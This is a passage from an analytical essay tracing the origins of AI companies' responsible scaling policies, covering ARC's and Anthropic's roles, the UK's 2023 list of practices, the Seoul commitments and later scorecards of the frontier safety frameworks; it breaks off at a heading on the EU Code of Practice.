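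When ARI was writing, in November 2025, New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The next month Governor Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. This is what one would expect if a weak law can weaken a stronger one. It does not settle the cause, since a governor may want to spare companies two sets of rules, or may give in to lobbying that would have happened anyway.

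The harm could also begin before anyone drafts a bill. A commenter on Hubinger's post worried that policymakers would think too highly of RSPs, whose commitments were vague about safeguards for the most dangerous models. The same commenter disliked that supporters of RSPs called a moratorium or a licensing system unrealistic, because when respected organisations say this, it becomes more likely to be true. Another feared that safety advocates would accept a policy because they believed it implied a later pause, but that companies would press on when the time came and regulators would agree that the companies had done everything practical.

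By 2026 some people who had helped write the rules had also grown impatient. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning and a lead author of the EU Code's safety chapter, published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in the newsletter *Transformer*. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, in part because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

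Bengio granted that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. His letter is partly a recruitment appeal for organisations like his own non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. It contains no evidence that company frameworks delayed any particular law. The letter is relevant here mainly because of timing. If catastrophe is possible within a few years, slow improvement in the rules may not help.

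### Whether a weak law gets stronger

Christiano wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they would get in the way of regulation, but he expected them to help. Like METR, he saw published policies as a source of information and experience for later regulation, and he added that critics could use the gaps in them to argue for a stricter law. Where he had seen people discuss voluntary RSPs, the most likely alternative seemed to be less action. He said he was not a policy expert, but he had found that people with more expertise broadly agreed.

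Hubinger also made a political argument, quoting an essay called *AI coordination needs clear wins*, which holds that people who use their influence successfully gain more of it. The essay cites research showing that American presidents' successes in Congress tend to bring further success. He also thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which most companies have committed to a standard and a few are pressing ahead without it. Both points are plausible, but they suit a rule that brings the remaining companies up to the leaders' standard. They give little reason to expect a rule that goes beyond that standard, which is what ARI and Bengio want.

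ARI accepts part of the reply. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and could probably update SB 53 if needed, and the law already requires an agency to recommend changes to its key definitions every year. But amending a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement on the need, so ARI wants any federal version to let an agency set standards, change which companies the law covers and respond to emergencies. ARI would draw some of those standards from the best of the companies' own commitments, and it accepts company practice as a starting point as long as someone has the authority to go beyond it.

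The ceiling therefore depends a good deal on which government passes the law and what else that law forbids. A weak state law leaves other states free to pass stronger ones. A weak federal law with preemption, such as the White House has recommended, would stop them. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits. Christiano predicted this kind of progress, but ARI had pointed to Illinois and Michigan bills with audit requirements before SB 53 took effect, so evidence gathered under SB 53 cannot have prompted those bills.

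A disclosure law may also produce weak evidence for a stricter one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments and report serious incidents to the state. If no independent person checks the reports, legislators may be learning mostly what the companies chose to measure. Such reports are still more useful than none, especially when two companies describe similar models differently. But audited results would be stronger grounds for tightening a law, which is an argument for requiring verification in the first law instead of waiting for the second.

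People also disagree about how much even a strong version would achieve. Christiano guessed that very good RSPs could cut the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. When a commenter called this wild, Christiano explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, not just voluntary policies. The commenter estimated that a strong international treaty would lower the risk from about 60% to about 50%, because making advanced AI safe might be too hard. Neither estimate is much use for judging SB 53, which is far weaker than what either of them had in mind.

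### Replaceable or harmful

The two complaints are hard to reconcile if they are both about the same content. If outsiders would have written much the same framework in 2023, with capability thresholds, published policies and no numerical limit on risk, then the companies' contribution was replaceable, but the resulting laws would have been about as weak without them. If company practice instead made the law weaker, then the companies did make a difference, although a bad one.

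A critic can still hold both views by claiming that outsiders would have supplied something better. Khlaaf and Myers West come close to this when they describe AI companies as displacing methods that already worked. But the critic must then also show that there was a stricter template someone could have adapted to AI in time, and that legislators were willing to enact it over the companies' opposition. SaferAI's framework supports the first point, though it appeared late. New York's legislature passed the state's original bill, which supports the second, but the governor did not sign it in that form.

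The argument from risk management bears mainly on the fourth of the five links in the developers' case, which is that non-developers would not have supplied the content as well or as soon. Christiano and Hubinger can concede that outsiders could have written a framework, since METR largely did. They disagree with Campos and colleagues about whether a rough policy that a company had adopted was worth more than a rigorous one that nobody had yet adapted to AI.

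The argument that copying companies makes weak law holds only if the third link, that public rules took their content from the companies, is at least partly true. Critics who blame company templates for the gaps in SB 53 accept that the templates had influence. They disagree with Anthropic about the fifth link, whether the result reduces risk, which depends on whether legislators would otherwise have passed something stricter or nothing at all. Neither argument depends much on the first two links, whether Anthropic invented the safety framework and whether its rivals copied it.

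## Who wrote the first templates in 2023

Between 13 September and 27 October 2023, a California senator, Anthropic, METR and the British government each published a version of responsible scaling. Judging by the documents, the content appears to have come mostly from Paul Christiano. He or his Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then included METR under the name ARC Evals, had advised or worked with all four. The first step in the developers' case is that Anthropic originated the content of the safety framework, which would mean that the other three versions owed a lot to Anthropic's.

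### A bill before any company policy

The California bill, SB 294, came first. TIME (2023) reported on 13 September that Senator Wiener would introduce it that day. It was an intent bill of less than three pages. California legislators use such bills to collect comments on an idea before writing the full text. Wiener left open how much computing power would bring a model under the rules, and he admitted that no state agency could yet implement them. The bill did not advance, according to BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023). Wiener returned to the subject with SB 1047 and SB 53.

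In the press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), the senator's office wrote that AI labs would have to "practice responsible scaling". Each company at the frontier would give the state a plan explaining which risks it tested for and how it would improve the tests. The plan would also describe the extra safety measures the company would take at signs of danger, and when it would consider it dangerous to give a model unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing body would assess the plans and audit companies where necessary. SB 53, which California passed two years later, requires similar disclosures but does not provide for routine checks of this kind.

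In a statement for the press release, Christiano said that AI labs could remove most of the risk, and keep almost all of the benefit, if they had clear policies for spotting and responding to early warning signs. By requiring such policies, California could hold the labs to account. The senator's office said it had consulted ARC on the bill. Wiener also mentioned consulting unnamed industry experts, so companies may have had some influence too.

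A legislator had therefore proposed requiring something like an RSP six days before any company published one, so the legislator cannot have copied Anthropic's published policy. Anthropic is also unlikely to have written a long policy, and got its board to approve it, in response to a three-page bill from the week before. A shared source explains the timing much better, and ARC had advised on both the bill and the policy.

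### What Anthropic owed to ARC

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. It thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the announcement on 19 September, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the wider framework, which it said had inspired its own approach.

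METR published its description a week later. It credited Christiano with much of the "intellectual content and design" and thanked Chris Painter and Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Painter and Karnofsky had worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea.

METR wrote its page for developers in general. It listed five things that a good RSP should contain:

- **Limits:** the findings that would make further scaling unsafe.
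- **Protections:** the safeguards needed to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early warning signs.
- **Response:** the developer's readiness to pause if it cannot improve its safeguards quickly.
- **Accountability:** ways for outsiders to verify and criticise what the developer does.

METR also published sample language for each. Its two worked examples covered bioweapons and a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. METR thought an RSP might have to commit the developer to pausing indefinitely for some imaginable models, such as one that could cause human extinction.

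Although non-developers wrote the template, its promise to pause also had an exception for competition. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it suggested that a developer might continue scaling if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

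Anthropic had to settle many details that METR had left to each developer. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Under one numerical threshold, a model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded on 50% of a list of tasks related to surviving and replicating without human help. The test covered any ability that Anthropic could bring out with further work for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

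Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left other companies' models out of that baseline. Otherwise, a dangerous model already on the market would have given developers an excuse to release another.

Some of this content came from earlier work inside the company. Anthropic had already done what it called frontier red teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model. It used the results to judge that Claude 2, its best model at the time, belonged at ASL-2, and planned to turn the work into more systematic bioweapons tests. Many of its ASL-2 measures also overlapped with voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made at the White House in July 2023. But Anthropic had again consulted Christiano and ARC Evals on the autonomy tests.

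It is less clear who first tested models for dangerous abilities. In a discussion among Anthropic's founders, excerpted and annotated in *Anthropic leadership conversation*, co-founder Jack Clark said that other labs had copied the company's Frontier Red Team almost immediately. Commenters disagreed. One, who had been on a team with Beth Barnes and Jade Leung in spring 2022, thought the idea of such tests came mostly from those two. Another recalled that Barnes started METR that June. These are memories of events two years earlier, and the first commenter asked others to correct the account.

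### Amodei's later account

In the same discussion, which Anthropic released in 2024 as the video *Building Anthropic*, Amodei gave the company a larger part in the origin of the RSP. He said he and Christiano first talked about it in late 2022. They initially considered stopping at a particular scale until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single stopping point seemed strange to them, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with tests and stricter safety and security measures.

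They then decided that a third party should present the idea, because other companies would be less likely to adopt it if one company proposed it. By Amodei's account, Christiano "went off and designed it", and many features changed, while Anthropic worked in parallel on its own version. Amodei wrote at least one of the drafts. Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, included "Paul" and three Anthropic colleagues when she listed people who had worked on the main ideas.

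If Amodei is right, the if-then structure came out of a conversation between the head of a frontier developer and a researcher at a non-profit. However, he recalled that Christiano announced the concept first and Anthropic followed within a month or two, but Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's description came out. He may have been thinking of an earlier private presentation, or of Christiano's public support for SB 294. He was also speaking two years later, when his company had become well known for its RSP.

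But his account makes the credits from 2023 a little less convincing. A company doesn't usually give away credit it deserves, so Anthropic's statement that ARC Evals originated the framework would normally be strong evidence. But if Anthropic thought rivals would accept the idea more readily from a third party, it had a reason to emphasise ARC's part. In both accounts, Christiano did most of the design. They differ mainly on how much Amodei contributed before the design began.

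### The British government's version

Britain was preparing to host the November AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government told Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that formal talks with countries and frontier developers had begun on 4 September. One of the summit's five objectives concerned the measures that individual organisations should take. Later in September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked companies for their safety policies, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023).

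The request covered nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic answered in a letter of 5 October, later published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). In the section on responsible capability scaling, the company said it was "heartened" that the government had advocated the idea, and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Within about two weeks of the first RSP, the government was asking Anthropic's competitors whether they had similar policies.

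Officials could have learned of the idea from Anthropic, but they also had close contact with the people Anthropic credited. The government had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to research AI risks. In September the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* (2023) named Christiano as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to see whether they could replicate on their own. The Taskforce wanted neutral outsiders to develop such tests so that companies would not be assessing their own models. It needed the help because the responsible department had employed only one frontier AI researcher in June.

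Other non-developers were also involved. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, wrote memos for British policymakers and seconded staff to the same department, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*. It had also asked experts from AI labs, academia and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, found a lot of agreement, and shared the results with officials in Britain and the EU. The Taskforce's partners included Heidy Khlaaf, then at a cybersecurity firm and later a critic of the companies' safety methods, so the British government was not relying only on supporters of RSPs.

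On 27 October the UK government published its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Leading companies had already committed in July to six of its nine processes. The government divided responsible capability scaling, one of the other three, into seven practices. The table compares these with the two versions that non-developers had helped to write in September.

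| UK government, October 2023 | SB 294, September 2023 | METR, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring | Companies disclose their tests and how they will improve them | Evaluation |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Companies state when adding new abilities would be dangerous | Limits |
| Commit to safeguards at each threshold, then reassess the remaining risk | Companies state how they will respond to signs of danger | Protections |
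| Adapt safeguards to each stage of development and deployment | No direct equivalent | Different safeguards for building and for deploying a model |
| Prepare to pause if the agreed safeguards are missing | No explicit duty to pause | Response |
| Share details with governments and other companies | Companies give their plans to the state | No direct equivalent |
| Ensure internal accountability and outside verification | A reviewing body assesses plans and can order audits | Accountability |

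The British version is close to METR's, but Anthropic's RSP also had thresholds, matching safeguards and a promise to pause. The overlap therefore cannot show whether officials worked from METR's page, Anthropic's policy or conversations with people who knew both.

The government also went beyond METR's page. It suggested that companies tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deploying it. It wanted companies to consult outsiders when setting thresholds, and to make them specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also mentioned reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a test it described as standard in many other contexts. These additions look more like the work of regulators and risk specialists than of an AI company.

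The government said it had drawn on research institutes, academia, companies and civil society, but it did not say which source had supplied which practice. It said companies were already following some of the practices, while others were still under discussion. It stressed that the list was not government policy and that companies were best placed to decide what applied to them.

### The first scorecard

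Six companies published their safety policies on the day the government published its list. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, led a group of 15 people who compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023). They split the list into 42 practices and gave each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked every score.

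Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Anthropic did particularly well on responsible capability scaling because it was the only company that had published a policy. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, OpenAI had announced one, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. The government had described responsible capability scaling that day as "something several are already putting into action", which overstated companies' progress if it meant that they had policies in force.

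The result supports Anthropic's claim to have adopted an RSP first, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic was much safer than the others. Anthropic led Google DeepMind by about six points out of 84, and the seven scaling practices were worth 14, so the published RSP alone might account for the lead. Anthropic lost most of its points on checks of training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. All six companies failed some practices, such as inviting outsiders to examine their training data.

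Nate Soares of MIRI, a non-profit research institute, pointed out in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that the reviewers had measured how closely the policies matched the government's list, not how good they were. Soares, who wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans, also ranked Anthropic's policy first, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's, but would have given every company an F. His colleague Matthew Gray thought the two policies were about equal, and said that a proper evaluation would have to cover what companies had done as well as what they had written.

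As Soares noted, OpenAI chose a different name for its policy. It preferred "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much increase in scale. Anthropic and METR had both already defined "scaling" to include such improvements, so the disagreement was only about the name. Still, the choice suggests that OpenAI was thinking about the concept for itself and not just copying Anthropic's document.

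### Inventor, first adopter or part of a network

The claim that Anthropic invented the safety framework rests mainly on Amodei's recollection of late 2022, and even he says that Christiano designed it. Anthropic can fairly claim credit for the AI Safety Levels and many of the working details. It was also the first to bind itself to such a policy, by requiring board approval for any change to version 1.0.

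The evidence is better for the account that outsiders invented the idea and Anthropic adopted it first. Anthropic said roughly this in 2023, METR's credits are consistent with it, and ARC was helping with legislation before any company had an RSP. But this account makes the outsiders sound more separate from the companies than they were. Christiano had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. On the day Anthropic published its RSP, it named him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) records. Anthropic's board had to consult that trust before changing the RSP, so one of the policy's main outside designers had a formal part in overseeing it.

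The evidence best supports the view that a small network of developers and non-developers wrote the first templates. Besides his work for ARC, the California bill and the Taskforce, Christiano was one of eight experts who commented on *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's discussion paper for the summit. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as the person that "labs and governments turn to". Funding and staff moves also connected the organisations. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was GovAI's largest funder, and two GovAI employees left for Anthropic during this period. One commenter on the trust's announcement complained that people close to Open Philanthropy held all the powerful roles. None of this is improper, and a new field has few experts, but it means that the four similar documents are not independent judgements that responsible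 scaling was a good idea.

Public documents don't show exactly how much each person contributed, so any division of credit inside the network is partly guesswork. Amodei and Christiano talked in late 2022, and the first publications came in September 2023. Drafts from those months might show whether the thresholds came from Amodei, Christiano or someone else, and whether Anthropic changed ARC's design or mostly filled in the details. Officials' correspondence could show whether the British request was based on Anthropic's policy or was already under way before Anthropic published it.

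Amodei wanted a third party because he expected rivals to resist a policy that came from a single company. That expectation is in tension with the race to the top, which depends on rivals copying the company that leads. If he was right in 2022, some of the later spread of safety frameworks, which Anthropic counted as its own success, may have depended on ARC not being a competitor.

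## Whether other companies followed, and the Seoul commitments

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, and Anthropic's was the first. It is unclear whether the other eleven were following Anthropic, because governments began asking for such documents within weeks of Anthropic publishing its framework, and agreed a deadline with the companies the next year.

### The order of publication

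OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and the start-up Magic released a policy in July. The South Korean internet company Naver followed later that year.

The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) adds Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. These seven must have announced their frameworks in 2025. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025 and found that more than half had announced theirs that year.

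| Company | First framework | Relation to the Seoul summit (May 2024) and its deadline (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before the summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before the summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Month of the summit, but in preparation since 2023 |
| Magic | July 2024 | After the summit, though not one of the original signatories |
| Naver | 2024 | Between the summit and the deadline |
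| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI | 2025 | Year of the deadline |

All twelve companies had published frameworks before either SB 53 or the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in 2026, but legal deadlines seem to have affected the revisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached.

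### What the companies promised in Seoul

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. Apart from the duty to publish a framework, the commitments consist of eight numbered clauses. The table compares each clause with version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP and the list of good practices that the British government published in October 2023.

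| Seoul clause | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | UK list, October 2023 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, considering its context and safeguards as well as its capabilities | Test for named capabilities at fixed intervals | Assess risks before development and deployment, then keep monitoring | UK list |
| II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from governments | Set capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards | Set limits on acceptable risk, in consultation with governments | UK list |
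| III. Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards | List the safeguards for each safety level | Commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold | Neither; weaker than both |
| IV. Continue only if the remaining risk is below the threshold, and otherwise do not develop or deploy | Pause training or delay deployment until the safeguards are ready | Reassess the remaining risk, and prepare to pause | RSP for the promise, UK list for the test |
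| V. Keep investing in better methods, and contribute to standards | Define each new safety level before reaching it | Keep refining thresholds, and support the science of testing | UK list |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Have a named officer report to the board each quarter | Make named people accountable, and separate their roles | Both |
| VII. Publish how the company is carrying this out, and give governments the sensitive details | Publish test results where possible | Publish summaries, and give governments the details | UK list |
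| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, if they do | No direct equivalent | Tell governments how third parties take part, if they do | UK list |

Most of the clauses are closer to the British list. The last one even uses the same phrase, "how, if at all", about the role of outsiders. Governments also have a much larger part in the Seoul commitments than in the RSP. Anthropic had promised to share its test results with its board and trustees, and with the public where possible, but it had not promised to consult a government about its thresholds.

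The second clause also changes what a threshold means. A model that crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds needed stricter safeguards, but the company could still build and sell it once they were in place. A Seoul threshold is the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. This is closer to the British idea of a limit on acceptable risk, and to the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues later found missing from company policies. However, a note at the end of the AGORA copy lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so Anthropic could keep its existing thresholds.

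The promise to stop owes more to the RSP. The British government had only suggested that companies prepare to pause, for example by warning customers that they might lose access. Anthropic had committed to pausing whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its safeguards, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to. The Seoul version is stricter in one respect, because it lacks the RSP's exception for extreme emergencies. Under that exception, Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments if, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless scaling.

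Part of the Seoul text comes from neither document. The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, from external testing to research on society's greatest challenges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight commitments that companies made at the White House from July 2023, and the Seoul items match them one for one, in the same order. Those commitments predate the first RSP.

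The Seoul commitments therefore look like a government document that combined at least three earlier ones. But they were not independent of the companies. British officials had worked with the same people who helped Anthropic, and the companies probably helped shape the final wording. In August 2024 METR also judged that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already contained the elements the clauses called for. These three companies already had frameworks, so signing mostly confirmed what they had written, while the other thirteen had new work to do.

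### How many kept the promise

Ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework, as did Magic and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models.

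Some of the missing companies had been enthusiastic at the time. In the UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

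Keeping the whole promise also required more than publishing something. On 19 February 2025, just after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept it. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group's press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, names Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that fell short.

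METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that all of them described safeguards for deployed models and some kind of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine had capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, as the fourth Seoul clause requires. Amazon and xAI, for instance, said when they would hold back a model but not when they would stop developing one.

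METR checked whether each element was present, so a vague condition counted as much as a precise one. Even by this generous measure, fewer companies promised to stop than published a framework.

### Why the others published

OpenAI's framework was the next to appear, and it may have followed Anthropic's example. But before OpenAI published it, the British government had also asked companies for such policies, and OpenAI had announced the framework in reply. By then Google DeepMind was preparing its own. Both companies may have been responding to Anthropic, to the British request or to the outsiders who had promoted the idea, and the dates fit all three explanations.

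The content of the frameworks is a better test, since a company that copied Anthropic might keep some of its more distinctive choices. Other companies did not widely adopt the numbered AI Safety Levels, Anthropic's most recognisable invention. OpenAI's current framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and Meta uses moderate, high and critical. When Britain asked Microsoft for its policy in 2023, the company pointed to OpenAI's, so it may well have borrowed from OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

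A less visible choice did reappear, which was to leave other companies' models out of the baseline for a model's danger. OpenAI's second version measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's third version uses a baseline without generative AI. This is the best textual sign of Anthropic's influence on its closest rivals. But the choice is fairly obvious for anyone who wants to know how much danger AI adds, and both versions came well after the first RSP. SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

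On the central subject of bioweapons, the frameworks describe a similar risk, that AI could help people without expert training, but they word it differently. Anthropic was concerned about help for people with something like an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI about anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and G42 about a person with only introductory experience in biology. METR's example in 2023 had been a would-be terrorist who lacked the necessary expertise. The companies could all have taken the idea from METR or from each other.

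Rivals' stated reasons do little to support Anthropic's case. In the Seoul press release, Tom Lue of Google DeepMind said the commitments would "help establish important best practices on frontier AI safety among leading developers". David Zapolsky of Amazon called them "the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms". Brad Smith of Microsoft traced Microsoft's work on responsible AI back to 2016, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI offered OpenAI's framework as an example of practices others should now adopt. Nick Clegg of Meta talked mainly about open-source models and wanted governments to streamline their initiatives.

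None of them mentioned Anthropic or losing recruits, which Amodei believes pushes rivals to copy good practice. Companies are unlikely to credit a competitor in a government press release, so the omission proves little, but it leaves Amodei's recollections as the main evidence for his explanation. Staff moving between companies could also have spread the idea, but the clearest moves described so far, including Karnofsky's, were to Anthropic, so they cannot explain how its rivals got it.

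The Seoul deadline better explains why the later companies published. Seven of the twelve frameworks date from the year of the deadline, and six of those seven companies had signed the commitments in May 2024. Naver and G42 probably lose few job candidates to Anthropic, yet both published after promising two governments that they would. Magic is an exception. It published in July 2024 without having signed at the summit, so example or persuasion must have been enough.

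Promises to governments did not work on every company, as Mistral and Zhipu show, and they may have been better at getting companies to produce documents than to accept anything more intrusive. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

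METR was influential throughout the period. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* credits it with a "crucial role in popularizing the concept". METR offers to advise companies that are considering a framework, and it has written example drafts, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier. The offer doesn't show that any particular company accepted its help, and METR has its own reasons to think its work mattered. Still, it could approach every company without competing with any of them, which is what Amodei and Christiano had wanted from a third party in 2022.

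Anthropic's example probably made it easier for METR and the British government to argue that such a policy was practical, and its influence is most plausible for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For most of the other companies, the Seoul commitments explain the timing of their policies at least as well. This makes the second link in the developers' case weaker than Anthropic's account suggests, because governments helped to spread the practice rather than only writing it into rules once it had spread.

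### What the frameworks are worth

If companies were racing to the top, they would copy each other's best practices as well as the general idea of a safety framework. We can check this using the SaferAI study, which scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

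Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, but that reflects the standard as much as the company, since SaferAI was applying the framework that its own staff had proposed. A more useful figure is 54%, which a hypothetical company would score by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. No company came close, although each practice was already public and at least one competitor had accepted it.

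The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive in charge of risk, while the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Risk executives and internal audits are common in other industries and need no new science, so they should be among the easiest things to copy. Most of the frameworks were less than a year old, and the companies may have needed more time. But the results suggest that rivals were much readier to adopt a framework than to copy the stronger parts of existing ones.

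SaferAI graded companies' written frameworks, but a company may do more or less than its framework describes. Wang and colleagues tried to measure conduct instead, using the White House commitments that the Seoul signatories later reaffirmed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

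The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. This could mean that the leading companies learn from each other, but they also have the most staff to carry out commitments and write about them. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. The low scores are partly due to the method, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for undisclosed measures, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. They also thought this commitment a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models. But the eleven included Meta and Cohere, which do develop models, and METR's bioweapons example depends on keeping weights away from thieves.

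Another limitation, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, is that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and which capabilities would exceed that level. The actual threshold therefore often becomes clear only when a company restricts or delays a model. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether the company kept its promise or made a new decision.

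The Future of Life Institute issued the most recent grades in July 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assessed nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For safety frameworks they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Zhipu and the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, but each got a D-, largely as credit for the regulations they work under. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

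Anthropic has come first in all three rankings of what companies have written about managing severe risks, starting with the British scorecard of 2023. There is less evidence that the others are catching up. In the institute's overall grades, which cover much more than frameworks, only Meta had improved since the previous edition in winter 2025, while OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. The comparison is not exact, because the institute had added two indicators, on harmful incidents and military use.

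The reviewers thought the newer frameworks were fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions. They also found that four of the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework and set numerical thresholds, but it had no procedure that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

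## What the EU Code of Practice took from company frameworks

The European Union gave providers of the most advanced AI models legal duties before anyone had written detailed guidance on how to meet them. The Code of Practice supplied that guidance in July 2025, and Anthropic claimed part of the credit almost at once. The third link in the developers' case is that public rules took their content from the companies. Europe is a good test of that claim because the Code's drafters had a statute to work from as well as the companies' documents.

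### The duties behind the Code

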